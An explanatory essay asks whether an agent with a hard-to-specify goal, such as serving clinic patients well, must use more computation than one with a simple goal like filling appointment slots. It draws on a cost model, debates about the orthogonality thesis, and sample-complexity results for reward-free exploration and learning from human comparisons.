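# Do Hard-to-Specify Goals Cost a Capable Agent More Computation?

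## What the question asks and how the cost is counted

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. It uses computation to learn what the goal demands, predict where each available course of action would lead, and judge which result is best. If the goal is to fill a clinic's appointment book, a program can judge a result almost instantly by counting the filled slots. Judging whether the clinic has served its patients well is much harder, because nobody can write a short rule that defines "well", and the program has to infer what many different people want. Most of what people would like a capable AI system to do is closer to serving patients well than to filling slots.

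The question is whether an agent with a hard-to-specify goal must keep using more computation than an equally capable agent with a simple one. If it must, and the difference is large, agents with simple goals have a lasting advantage. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* sets out a well-known position, which in its strong form holds that an agent is no harder to run than its goal is to pursue. This leaves open how hard the goal is to pursue, which depends on what computation one counts.

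### Two agents in a clinic

Clinics lose time and money when patients miss appointments. The imaging department at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children schedules about 3,000 scans a month, and even a small rate of missed scans can be costly, according to *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times*. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* describes a system that predicts each patient's chance of not turning up and double-books slots accordingly, to keep the clinic's costs down. Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, give an example of how such schedulers work. Five patients have to fit into four half-hour slots between nine and eleven. One component predicts who will show up, and another searches for the timetable with the lowest "schedule cost", a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle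 time and the doctor's overtime.

Suppose two idealised agents have the same hardware, records and no-show predictor. The slot-filling agent maximises the number of appointments that patients attend, so it scores a draft timetable by adding up the predicted probabilities of attendance. The care agent tries to serve patients well, so its score for the same draft depends on things it can't calculate from the calendar, such as whether one patient would rather wait a week for the doctor they know, whether a morning appointment would cost another a day's pay, and whether a "routine" request describes a symptom that shouldn't wait.

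Filled slots are a proxy, an easily computed measure that stands in for what the clinic cares about, and real schedulers have shown how proxies can go wrong. Shanklin and colleagues report that Black patients in the United States have historically been more likely to miss appointments, for reasons related to income. An accurate predictor learns this pattern, and the most efficient timetable then gives those patients the slots with the longest waits. Fixing this took little extra computation. Shanklin and colleagues kept the predictor but changed the optimiser's objective, and one version removed the disparity with accuracy comparable to the best existing systems. They also suggest a constraint: if 30% of patients are Black, consider only timetables that give them at least 20% of the desirable slots. A computer can check that as quickly as it counts appointments. Moral content alone therefore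 doesn't make a goal computationally demanding, but the care agent runs into difficulty when nobody knows which constraints to write.

### Long, hard to learn, expensive to evaluate

People who call a goal "complex" may mean that it is long to describe, hard to learn, or takes a lot of computation to evaluate. These properties often occur together, but not always, and they add to the total computation at different times.

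A standard measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity, the size of the shortest program that specifies something. Arbital's *Complexity of value* argues that human values are long in this sense. To make the claim intuitive, it cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of what people seem to value for its own sake, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and good reputation. None of the items looks reducible to the others, and a page of code would not capture them. But length by itself mostly adds to the storage needed. If a clinic had a rulebook with ten thousand entries about which procedure may follow which, a program could still find the relevant entry at once.

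Difficulty of learning is the amount of evidence the agent needs to identify the goal. A patient's preferred weekday takes one word to state and one comparison to check, but the agent can't work it out by reasoning alone and has to ask or observe many bookings. For richer goals, the evidence may never be enough. Arbital describes a hypothetical 1,000-byte specification for which a set of labelled examples leaves 50 bytes ambiguous, possibly the 50 that matter.

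Evaluation cost is the computation needed to judge one outcome or plan once the agent has the goal. It can be high even when the goal has a short description. The same article concedes that some quite small program, perhaps a machine with 100 states, might pick out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until something like humanity emerged. That would take far too much computation for an agent to use the goal in practice.

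The care agent probably faces all three, so they are easy to confuse. Only evaluation cost recurs automatically with every plan the agent considers.

### Planning, reward and limited agents

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. The standard setting for comparing policies is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts: states, actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to each other state, and a reward, which is a number that scores each action in each state. In the clinic, the state is the calendar plus the waiting list, and an action is offering somebody an appointment, such as Tuesday at ten. The probabilities cover whether that person accepts and turns up, and the slot-filling agent's reward is one point per attended appointment. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected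 sum of rewards.

In an MDP, as Murphy describes the model, the environment sends the reward to the agent, so the computation needed to work out the reward isn't counted. That is harmless for the slot-filling agent, but for the care agent it leaves out the computation at issue.

Planning, on the simplest view, is search over candidate plans. The agent proposes a plan, predicts what would follow, scores the prediction and keeps the best plan so far. Arbital reduces this to two questions, using paperclips as its example. For attended appointments, the questions are how many would result from a given policy, and how to find a policy that results in many. Much of a good plan will consist of instrumental goals, which are worth having only because they help with something else. Both clinic agents, for example, want up-to-date phone numbers only as a means to their other goals.

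No real agent can search every plan. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed replacing the perfectly rational chooser of economic theory with one whose choices fit the information and computing capacity it actually has. The study of such choosers is called bounded rationality. Simon used chess as an example. From a middle-game position, eight moves by each side allow about 10^24 legal continuations. Simon analysed two such positions with fewer than 100 lines of play each by looking only for clearly won positions instead of grading every position on a fine scale. Simon's 1978 Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, described two ways to handle problems too big to optimise. One is to simplify the problem until its optimum is computable, as a clinic does when it aims for filled slots instead of patients' welfare.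 The other is to keep the richer problem and "satisfice", or settle for a good enough answer found with a reasonable amount of computation.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, defines the best limited agent, which satisficing does not. For a given machine and set of environments, the bounded-optimal agent is the one whose program scores highest on average among all the programs the machine can run. The score takes thinking time into account, so a chess program that finds the perfect move after its clock has run out still loses. A fair comparison of the two clinic agents likewise gives them the same machine and environment but different goals.

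### The cost model

A simple formula keeps the different costs apart:

Total cost = L + N·k·(p + f·v)

L is the one-time computation needed to learn the goal, N is the number of decisions the agent makes, and k is the number of candidate plans per decision. Generating one candidate and predicting its results takes p computation. Judging one candidate in full takes v, the evaluation cost, and f is the share of candidates judged in full. v also includes any forecasting that only the care agent needs, such as whether a patient will lose a day's pay.

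For the slot-filling agent L and v are close to zero, so its total is N·k·p. Dividing one total by the other gives the overhead ratio:

1 + f·v/p + L/(N·k·p)

As N grows the last term shrinks towards zero and the ratio tends to 1 + f·v/p. Learning costs fade, and evaluation costs stay.

Suppose each agent considers 1,000 timetables per decision (k = 1,000), a prediction takes one unit of computation (p = 1), a full judgement takes ten (v = 10), and the care agent judges every candidate (f = 1). Each decision then takes the care agent 11,000 units and the slot-filling agent 1,000. If learning takes another ten million units, the totals are as follows.

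| Decisions | Slot-filling agent | Care agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,011,000 | 10,011 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 21 million | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 11.01 billion | 11.01 |

At 3,000 bookings a month, one department would take almost 28 years to make a million decisions. A hundred such departments running the same software would take under four months. Sharing an agent therefore makes the learning computation per decision fall much sooner, but it doesn't change the eleven.

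The lasting overhead depends on v relative to p. If predicting a timetable's results took a detailed simulation using 1,000 units of computation, the same ten-unit judge would add only 1%. The share f matters just as much. Fully judging only one candidate in a hundred would bring the ratio in the original example down to 1.1, provided a filter that used less computation could be trusted with the other ninety-nine.

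The formula also assumes that the agent uses the L units of learning only once, which holds only if what it has learned about doesn't change. Patients and clinics do change. An agent that had to repeat its ten million units of learning every 10,000 decisions would use another 1,000 units per decision, permanently raising the ratio from 11 to 12.

### Computation, lost performance and delay

The care agent uses 11,000 units of computation and the slot-filling agent uses 1,000, but the clinic may notice the difference only as extra spending, slower results or worse timetables. If the clinic buys eleven times as many processors and the judging can run in parallel, it spends more money but gets equally good timetables just as quickly. If it keeps the original machine, each timetable takes eleven times as long. If the machine and the deadline are both fixed, the care agent can consider only about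 90 candidates, compared with the slot-filling agent's 1,000, so its timetable is worse.

If candidates are random draws from one large pool, the best of 1,000 falls on average at about the 99.9th percentile by the agent's own standard, and the best of 90 at about the 98.9th. The difference might be negligible, but if only one timetable in five hundred catches the urgent case, it might determine whether the agent finds one that does.

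Russell and Subramanian illustrate trade-offs of this kind with an automated mail sorter, which must read each address and route the letter before the next one arrives and jams the machine. In one example, three decision procedures take two, five and seven seconds and have quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a hard deadline at six seconds, the five-second procedure is the best choice, and the deadline reduces the achievable quality by 0.2 without adding any computation. If there is instead a fixed penalty for each second, the best procedure is the one with the highest quality after subtracting its total time penalty. At 0.05 per second, the seven-second procedure is best, with a net value of 0.35.

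Overhead measured in processor time and overhead measured in lost accuracy may therefore be the same overhead under different constraints. If so, adding the two measurements would count it twice.

### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

Extra computation may be unavoidable for every possible agent, for every known method, or only for the systems now in use. People arguing about hard-to-specify goals easily confuse these three claims, and the recent history of matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing, illustrates the risk of doing so.

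The textbook way to multiply two n-by-n matrices, or grids of numbers, takes on the order of n³ steps. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can get arbitrarily close to, a definition that *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) states formally. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that this exponent is below 2.81, and later work had lowered the bound to about 2.371 by 2024, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. No method known then did better, but better methods were possible, as the AI company OpenAI showed in October 2026 by proving that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. Its proof did not construct the algorithms explicitly, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* then supplied an explicit one.

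Three mathematicians, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, also showed that this style of argument could never do better than 9/4. Maier calls that a barrier for the method, since a quite different algorithm might still have done better. Settling the question requires a lower bound, a proof that no algorithm can use fewer than a stated number of operations. OpenAI released one in November and says it has formalised the result in Lean, a program that checks proofs. If the proof holds, the exponent is exactly 9/4, and the many researchers who expected it to be 2 were mistaken. Whether or not the proof holds, the exponent is not 2.371. Everyday computing has not changed, because the exponent describes growth for very large grids, not running times on actual machines.

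The care agent's factor of eleven is at best an upper bound, as 2.371 was in 2024. It depends on a particular design, which lists candidates and has a judge score them, and on a judge that happens to use ten units. The formula would not apply to an agent that acted straight from a trained policy without comparing candidates. Showing that no agent can avoid the extra work requires a lower bound, which is a proof that any program reaching a given standard of service must use at least a certain number of operations or ask patients at least a certain number of questions. A single working design that uses fewer is enough to refute such a claim.

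## The claim that an agent is only as costly as its goal

The orthogonality thesis does not rule out such a lower bound, although it can sound as if it does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) introduced it in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom's wording covers which agents are possible and leaves open how much computation they would use.

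The version of the orthogonality thesis on Arbital, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky edited with others, also addresses efficiency. Its weak form claims only that certain agents are possible. For example, making paperclips is tractable, meaning that a feasible amount of computation is enough to work out how, so there is a possible agent that makes paperclips for their own sake. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be complicated, inefficient or bad at reflecting on itself: "the agent is as tractable as the goal". *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses the same labels for a distinction unrelated to efficiency, with "strong" meaning that the thesis holds in any environment and "weak" that it holds in some.

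### Working for pay

Yudkowsky argues for the strong form with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens credibly offered people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they made. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips. They would also keep eating and doing research, because both would help them make more. This planning doesn't depend on why anyone wants paperclips, so an agent could do the same planning and act on it without being paid, and it should do at least as well as the people who did it for money.

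The conclusion would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by being too unintelligent to notice that they are pointless, while an agent paid to make them could be highly intelligent. Yudkowsky leaves the thesis open to this kind of objection. Arbital defines a goal's tractability only in terms of the search for external actions that achieve it, so any special difficulty an agent had in keeping its goal, or in designing a successor that shared it, would count against the thesis.

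Applied to the clinic, the payment argument compares a team of administrators offered a fortune for serving patients well with an agent that cares about patients for their own sake. Both have to find out who would lose a day's pay and whose "routine" request can't wait. In the cost model both use 11,000 units per timetable, so the strong thesis holds exactly, while the slot-filling agent still uses 1,000. The overhead ratio could take almost any value without contradicting Yudkowsky, because it compares agents with different goals, and his argument is about agents with the same goal but different motives.

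### A short goal that nobody could reach

The strong thesis has an exception for goals that are themselves intractable. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that wants the SHA512 hash of a digitised representation of the universe's quantum state to be 0 as often as possible. SHA512 is a standard function that turns any file into a string of 512 binary digits, and changing one character of the file scrambles the whole string. Nobody knows a much better way to get a particular string than trying different files until one produces it, which takes about 2^512 attempts on average, a number with 155 digits. People couldn't do this for any payment, so we shouldn't expect an agent that wanted it for its own sake to manage it either.

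Suppose an agent wants the hash of the clinic's calendar file to begin with twenty zero bits. The goal takes one line to state, and the agent can check any one timetable in a fraction of a millisecond. But it has to try about a million (2^20) timetables before one passes, and each further zero doubles that number. The search takes a lot of computation only because k, the number of candidates, is large, and k is large because a failed timetable gives the agent no hint about where to look next. Searching for a timetable that improves patient care probably takes fewer candidates but more computation for each one, because a small change to a decent timetable usually gives another decent timetable, but judging either one is slow.

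Yudkowsky's exception covers both kinds of difficulty, since searching for a policy that scores well includes scoring policies. The strong thesis is therefore compatible with a computational overhead for human values of 1% or a thousandfold. It only rules out computation beyond what the search requires, added just because the agent has that goal.

Yudkowsky expects the overhead to be small. In Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, he argues that most planning doesn't involve the final goal. An agent that wants paperclips might build interstellar probes to find more matter, and about twenty levels further down its list of sub-goals, it has to lay rails for a cart of titanium. Whoever plans the rails can mostly ignore what the titanium is for. Only options with large and distant consequences need checking against the final goal, such as building an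 independent superintelligence that wants nothing except to lay track. This means f is small in the cost model. Even if checking every strategy against human flourishing took 5% more computation, a competent agent would still do it, because helpers that used 5% less computation but hoarded everything they collected would be useless to it.

If judging a candidate takes ten units of computation and a prediction takes one, a 5% overhead means fully judging one candidate in two hundred. But the 5% is a supposition, and the argument mostly compares making paperclips with hoarding resources, which are both easy to check. It gives a good reason for an agent to accept the overhead but a weaker reason to think that the overhead is small. The article's example of a humane check is making sure that none of the agent's computations are sentient. That check would apply to planning the rails as much as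 anything else, so f would not be small. It also constrains how the agent thinks, while the main article limits the thesis to goals that concern results.

In comments on Arbital's main article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the question of how large an efficiency gap the thesis allows. Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had assumed a stricter test, in which efficiency approaches 100% as agents become more sophisticated. A permanent 5% overhead would meet Yudkowsky's test, since 1/1.05 is just over 95%, but not Christiano's.

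Christiano also thought that human values were a much more likely failure case than paperclips, and suggested a mechanism. If a system gives only 0.0000001% of its storage and internal communication to its goal, or one byte per gigabyte of storage, the goal can't guide what the system's small parts do. If medium-sized parts have to reflect the goal to serve it, a more complex goal means at least slightly more work. A pointer such as "I want whatever is written in the envelope over there" could shorten the goal, but might still be longer than the simplest goals. Christiano offered this mechanism as one of several possibilities, and emphasized more strongly how poorly anyone understood the question.

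### Armstrong's narrower thesis

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong defended a more modest claim: highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is of feasible complexity and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. A goal fails the complexity condition if it takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or if the agent needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. These are extreme cases, so the thesis still covers the care agent, whose judge is slow but not crippling. It doesn't establish how much computation that agent uses.

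The argument begins with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent that no computer could run. Armstrong pairs any measurable goal with a reward signal and lets AIXI maximise the signal. To extend the argument to machines that could exist, he imagines an AIXI-like super-agent that uses its enormous resources to design the physically possible agent that best achieves some goal G. Anyone who denies that an efficient agent for G can exist must hold that even this super-agent would fail to design one, and that a human society with a million years and every motive to succeed would fail too.

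Armstrong's argument gives abundant resources only to the designer, so it ignores the computation needed to find the design. The result is the best limited agent for G, much like Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal agent. That agent may still need much more computation than the best limited agent for another goal. For example, Armstrong's argument would still hold if the best possible agent for patient care needed eleven times as much computation as the best one for filling slots.

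Armstrong also leaves out the computation needed to measure the goal. In an earlier draft, posted on the forum LessWrong as *General purpose intelligence*, he described AIXI as working with any utility function, meaning any rule that scores outcomes. A reader objected that AIXI can maximise only what arrives through its senses, and that giving it a goal about the outside world would take major rewriting. The published version refers to reward signals instead, and a footnote sets aside the difficulties of measuring a goal. The care agent spends most of its computation on those difficulties.

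Armstrong's argument about oracles is more relevant to how much computation a goal requires. An oracle here is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. If a human-level AI with goal G has access to one, the two together can pursue G extremely well. The AI asks the oracle what each action would lead to, then picks the action whose result best meets G. Agents with any goal can share the work of prediction, the p in the cost model, but each still has to do its own judging. The care agent could ask the oracle what patients would say about each timetable, but that would replace some judging with more prediction, and the agent would still have to decide whose answer counts.

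### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the strong thesis. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (September 2024), Taylor argues that agents' values tend to change as their intelligence grows, but don't all converge on the same values. The title refers to a geometric picture in which goals and intelligence would be at right angles if they were independent, and would lie along a diagonal if all goals converged. Taylor thinks the truth is in between and guesses that it is about 3 degrees off the diagonal, but says it's unclear what question that guess answers.

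Taylor reads the strong thesis as a claim about code length:

K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + constant

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity. Taylor expects the sum to be wrong because a goal can reuse parts of the mind that has it. Suppose a planner takes a million bits and a description of good patient care takes 100,000, but 80,000 of those bits are already in the planner's model of patients. The whole agent then needs 1,020,000 bits instead of 1,100,000. Reuse may shorten the description most for agents with long goals about people, since a capable agent has to model people anyway. A definition of paperclips is short, so reusing parts of it would save fewer bits.

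In any case, a program's code length is a poor guide to how much computation it uses. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) distinguishes the two, and the calendar hash shows how widely they can differ. Even if Taylor's sum is exactly right, the care agent could use eleven times as much computation as the other agent. The two agents could also use the same amount if the sum is badly wrong.

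Taylor's next argument starts from bounded rationality. An ideal agent in decision theory assigns probabilities to possible outcomes and utilities to how good they would be, then picks the action with the highest expected utility. Any utilities can go with any probabilities, so the goal seems interchangeable. But the exact calculation is intractable in a complex environment, and Taylor concludes that we can't assume real agents' beliefs and values can be separated so easily. Smarter agents probably get closer to the ideal, partly because others can exploit inconsistent preferences. If so, their values change as they get smarter.

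Even in an ideal agent, one can move the boundary between beliefs and values. If an agent doubles the relative weight it gives to rain in its forecasts and halves the value of every outcome that occurs in the rain, it will choose the same timetables as before. Similarly, in the cost model, whether forecasting a patient's lost pay belongs to p or to v is partly a matter of convention.

This argument applies to simple goals as well as complicated ones. A paperclip maximiser can't calculate expected paperclips exactly either, so it also needs shortcuts. If messiness makes limited agents less efficient, that includes agents with simple goals, and the argument gives no reason to think the care agent loses more efficiency. Yudkowsky can also reply that the thesis requires only one efficient design for each goal, whatever most agents are like.

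Taylor's argument from ontology comes closer to identifying extra computation that an agent would have to do as it runs. An agent's ontology is the set of things its model of the world contains, such as patients, rooms and appointments, and the agent states its goal in terms of them. As it learns more, it replaces parts of the model, and the old goal may no longer fit. Taylor compares this to finding that a house has more rooms than you thought, connected in different ways, so you have to warp your old map to fit. Taylor knows of no satisfactory rule for doing this with goals, and suspects that any measure of acceptable warping would itself express a preference. This problem would count against the strong thesis even on Yudkowsky's terms, because it is about keeping a goal rather than finding actions that achieve it.

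It also affects simple goals. Taylor expects paperclips to be a natural category at around human intelligence and an increasingly unnatural one above it. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay by lumpenspace, develops this idea into a "compute penalty" on dumb goals. An agent devoted to paperclips has to keep translating between its best physics and a human-scale idea of bent wire, and to resist changes to itself that would let the idea drift. The essay does not estimate the size of the penalty.

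The slot-filling agent would meet a mild form of this problem if the clinic introduced video calls. It would need a ruling on whether a call that drops after two minutes counts as an attended appointment, and that ruling would hold until the next change. The care agent would have to reconsider privacy, comfort and much else, so one can extend Taylor's argument to claim that complex goals require more extra computation. But the agent does this computation only when its ontology changes, not for each timetable, so like repeated learning in the cost model, it adds little per decision if the changes are rare.

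### Goals that training makes cheap

Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* is about the systems people actually train. Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, meaning someone could build an agent for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, meaning a finished agent can switch between arbitrary goals. Millidge argues that runtime orthogonality takes a lot of computation.

An agent that can switch goals freely has a world model to predict consequences, a reward function to rank them, and a planner that uses both. Its owner can change the goal by replacing only the reward function. The two clinic agents have this design, but planning again at every step takes a lot of computation. Developers often use model-free reinforcement learning instead, which trains a network to output actions, or estimates of their value, directly. This amortises the planning by doing the computation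 during training, so each later decision is quick.

The saving makes the network specific to the reward it was trained on. If a clinic trained a network to fill appointment slots and then wanted it to provide good care, the network would have no separate goal that the clinic could replace, and the old policy might do badly at the new task. The network would also have learned only what helps to fill slots. If it had ignored whether patients left understanding their diagnosis, nobody could recover that information from it later.

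Trained systems therefore need much less computation for some goals than for others, depending on how closely the goal resembles the one they were trained on. A network trained on good care from the beginning could also decide quickly, if somebody could supply the judgements to train it on. Millidge doesn't discuss hard-to-specify goals, but the argument suggests that an agent still finding out what patients want needs some runtime flexibility, because its goal in effect changes while it works. It also has to keep information that might turn out to matter. How much computation this adds depends on how steeply efficiency falls as flexibility rises, which Millidge treats as the important open question and doesn't measure.

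Many of the replies objected more to the word "orthogonality" than to the engineering. After a complaint that the distinction between design and runtime appeared only in a footnote, Millidge promised to move it into the main text and suggested "well factoredness" as a possible name. A commenter on *orthogonality is expensive*, a summary of the post on LessWrong, pointed out that the thesis requires only that the agents be possible, not that they be identical except for a small data structure labelled "goals". The same commenter agreed that, given equal computation, agents with different goals would learn different things, such as more about metallurgy or more about prime numbers.

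In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *orthogonality is expensive*, a reader noted that "for any goal there is a possible AI that pursues it" doesn't mean that any given AI could take on every goal. Another reader replied that the quoted claim is trivially true, and that people often rely on a stronger one when they predict that an AI will keep a silly goal as it becomes far more intelligent. Yudkowsky's strong form isn't trivial, because it concerns efficiency. Specialised networks don't refute it, because if each goal had its own well-trained network, each agent could still be as efficient as its goal allowed.

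A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggested that human goals may even have an advantage in some current systems. Foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data, are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given that data, including most human goals. Such a model might need less extra training to look after patients than to pursue a simpler goal that nobody has ever had. The commenter thought this was most true before developers add reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes, and guessed that some of the flexibility remains afterward.

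## How much extra learning a hidden goal requires

An agent that doesn't yet know its goal doesn't know which facts will matter. A slot-filling agent that is new to a clinic can concentrate on who turns up. The care agent may find out later that patients care most about seeing the same doctor, and by then it needs to have noticed what disrupts that. Reinforcement learning theorists have calculated how much more such an agent has to observe. They measure this by sample complexity, the number of interactions an agent needs to find a policy close to the best one. In the cost model, any extra interactions add to L, the cost of learning.

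### Exploring without a goal

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts in an MDP for episodes of H steps each. It sees which states follow which actions but gets no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act. It receives a reward function, possibly an awkward one, and has to compute a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best. Real projects often work this way. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drug trial, whose data researchers may have to reanalyse for outcomes that nobody specified at the start.

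In Jin and colleagues' method, the agent first practises on temporary goals. For each state and each step, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find a policy that gets there. It then follows a mixture of these policies, records what happens, and estimates the transition probabilities from the records. Once it has the real reward function, it plans with those estimates. The method ignores states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, since they add almost nothing to the expected total reward. But if one rare disaster outweighs thousands of ordinary appointments, the agent has to set ε much lower to account for it, and the number of episodes grows as 1/ε².

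With S states and A actions, this exploration takes on the order of S²A/ε² episodes, multiplied by a power of H. Jin and colleagues also proved that any method needs at least about S²AH²/ε² episodes. An agent that knows its reward function from the start needs only about SAH²/ε², so preparing for every goal multiplies the number of episodes by S. Ridel and Cohen (2026) determined the power of H for environments whose transition probabilities can differ from step to step, in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*. In these environments the agent needs about S²AH³/ε² episodes, which is again S times the SAH³/ε² needed for a known reward.

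A small example shows where the factor comes from. Suppose the clinic can remind patients by text or by phone, and each reminder leads to one of 21 outcomes, such as arriving on time, arriving late or arriving without the right documents. If the agent knows how much each outcome is worth, on a scale from 0 to 1, it needs to estimate only the average worth of the outcomes for each kind of reminder. About 64 trials reduce the typical error in that average to 0.05. If the agent has to be ready for any scoring, it needs the probabilities of all 21 outcomes, because a later scoring might give a score of 1 to exactly those outcomes whose probabilities the data overstate. When the outcomes are equally likely, a typical error of 0.05 under such a scoring requires about 1,270 trials, or 20 times as many. The lower-bound proof puts roughly S choices like this one into a single MDP, each with roughly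 S possible outcomes.

The agent needs the extra factor of S in episodes only if it has to be ready for every possible goal. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that explores without a reward but will later receive one from a fixed list, which may be long but not exponentially long. Such an agent needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, the same as if it had known its reward from the start. The reminders example shows why. If the clinic writes down its candidate scorings before the trials begin, none of them can be fitted to the errors in the data, so overstated and understated outcomes mostly cancel out. An algorithm in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise needs only an extra factor equal to the logarithm of the list's length. For a list of 2^S goals, that logarithm is about S, which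 fits the bound for all goals.

The table gives the figures for a very small clinic with 20 states and 5 actions, leaving out H, ε and logarithms.

| Goal the agent must be ready for | Episodes, in order of magnitude | Small clinic |
|---|---|---|
| One known reward function | SA | 100 |
| Any reward function on a fixed list | SA | 100 |
| Any reward function at all | S²A | 2,000 |

The saving for fixed lists is certain only at high accuracy. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm needs an additional S²AH⁴/ε episodes, and this term is the larger one until ε falls below 1/(SH). In the small clinic with ten steps per episode, that threshold is 0.005, on a total reward that can reach ten.

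Which row applies to the care agent depends on how people settle on its goal. If the staff can list a few thousand candidate accounts of good care in advance, hiding the right one adds little exploration. More often, as Jin and colleagues point out, designers adjust a reward function by trial and error after seeing what the agent does. Those revisions depend on the data, so only the S²A guarantee covers them. Exploring once for every goal may still take fewer episodes in total, because exploring afresh takes about SA episodes per revision. The two approaches break even after about S revisions, or 20 in the small clinic.

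### Why structure removes the factor

In a realistic clinic S is very large, since a calendar with just 30 slots, each free or taken, has more than a billion states. But even SA is too large to be practical at that size, because an agent that treated every calendar as unrelated to the others would have to try each action in each one. Any workable agent, whatever its goal, has to generalise from calendars it has seen to calendars it hasn't.

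Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, analysed a simple form of generalisation called a linear MDP. The agent has a known list of d features that describe any action in any state, such as the length of the wait, the time of day and whether the patient knows the doctor. Both the transition probabilities and the rewards are weighted sums of these features. An agent can then prepare for every reward function with about d²H⁵/ε² episodes. They also proved that an agent that knows its reward function still needs at least about d²H²/ε² episodes in the worst case. Neither formula depends on the number of states, so with 50 features the d² factor is 2,500 however many calendars there are.

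The features let the agent apply what it learns from one calendar to others with similar features. They also limit a later reward function to d weights at each step, so it can no longer single out an arbitrary handful of states. The gap is also smaller because, in the worst case, an agent with a known goal has to explore every combination of features anyway. The result doesn't establish how the horizon affects the gap. The two formulas differ by a factor of H³, which is 1,000 for a ten-step episode, so a hidden goal might still require noticeably more learning.

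The guarantee also covers only goals that the features can express. Choosing a list of features rich enough to express any plausible account of good care is part of the extra work a hidden goal requires, but these theorems assume the list is already given.

### Learning from comparisons

In the cases so far, the agent is eventually given a reward function. Nobody can write one for good care, but people can often judge which of two results is better, and developers use such comparisons to train large language models. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) showed in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that existing algorithms can learn from comparisons "with small or no extra costs". They used reductions, which turn one problem into another that is already solved.

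Their reduction to ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that people's answers reflect a hidden reward function. The larger the difference in reward between two results, the more likely a person is to pick the better one, and the agent knows the curve that relates the two. An interface then stands between the people and the learning algorithm and works as follows:

1. It keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far.
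2. When the algorithm requests the reward for some result, the interface checks whether the functions in the set roughly agree about it. If they do, it returns that value without asking anybody.
3. If they disagree, it asks people to compare the result with a fixed reference result, many times over.
4. It converts the share of favourable answers into a difference in reward, and discards the functions that don't fit.

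The algorithm needs no more interactions with the environment than it would if it could see the reward, which for an MDP without structure is about H³SA/ε² episodes. Wang and colleagues count the human answers separately, with an upper limit of about H²S²A²/(α²ε²), where α is the lowest slope of the curve. Dividing the second figure by the first gives SA/(Hα²) comparisons per episode. For the small clinic, with ten steps per episode and α = 0.2, that comes to 250. At a minute per comparison, someone would spend more than four hours on each episode, which a simulator might run in milliseconds. The formulas omit constants and are upper limits, so the real number could be much lower. But the "small or no extra costs" cover only environment samples and algorithms, and leave out the human labour.

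Here, a more complicated goal also directly requires more learning. The number of comparisons grows with roughly the square of a measure of how many independent things the reward function could depend on, not with the number of episodes the learning algorithm runs. If good care depends on twice as many separate considerations, the limit on comparisons is about four times as high.

A small slope α can make the number much larger. Suppose people compare whole episodes and their choices follow the logistic curve, the usual S-shaped curve. When one episode is much better than another, almost everybody picks it, so the answers give very little information about how much better it is. Wang and colleagues note that α then shrinks exponentially with the length of the episode. With ten steps and the standard curve, α can be as low as about 0.00005, which makes 1/α² nearly 500 million. Comparing single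 steps avoids much of this problem, but people then have to judge a single booking without seeing what it leads to.

Perfectly consistent answers make the goal even harder to learn. Suppose every patient prefers seeing their own doctor this week to seeing an unfamiliar one this week, and prefers either to waiting a month. Those answers don't settle whether a guaranteed appointment with an unfamiliar doctor is better than an even chance of seeing their own doctor or waiting a month. Wang and colleagues proved that when people never make mistakes, any number of comparisons of this kind can leave the best policy undetermined. The same can happen when the agent doesn't know the curve relating the strength of a preference to how reliably people choose the option they prefer, even if only two curves are possible.

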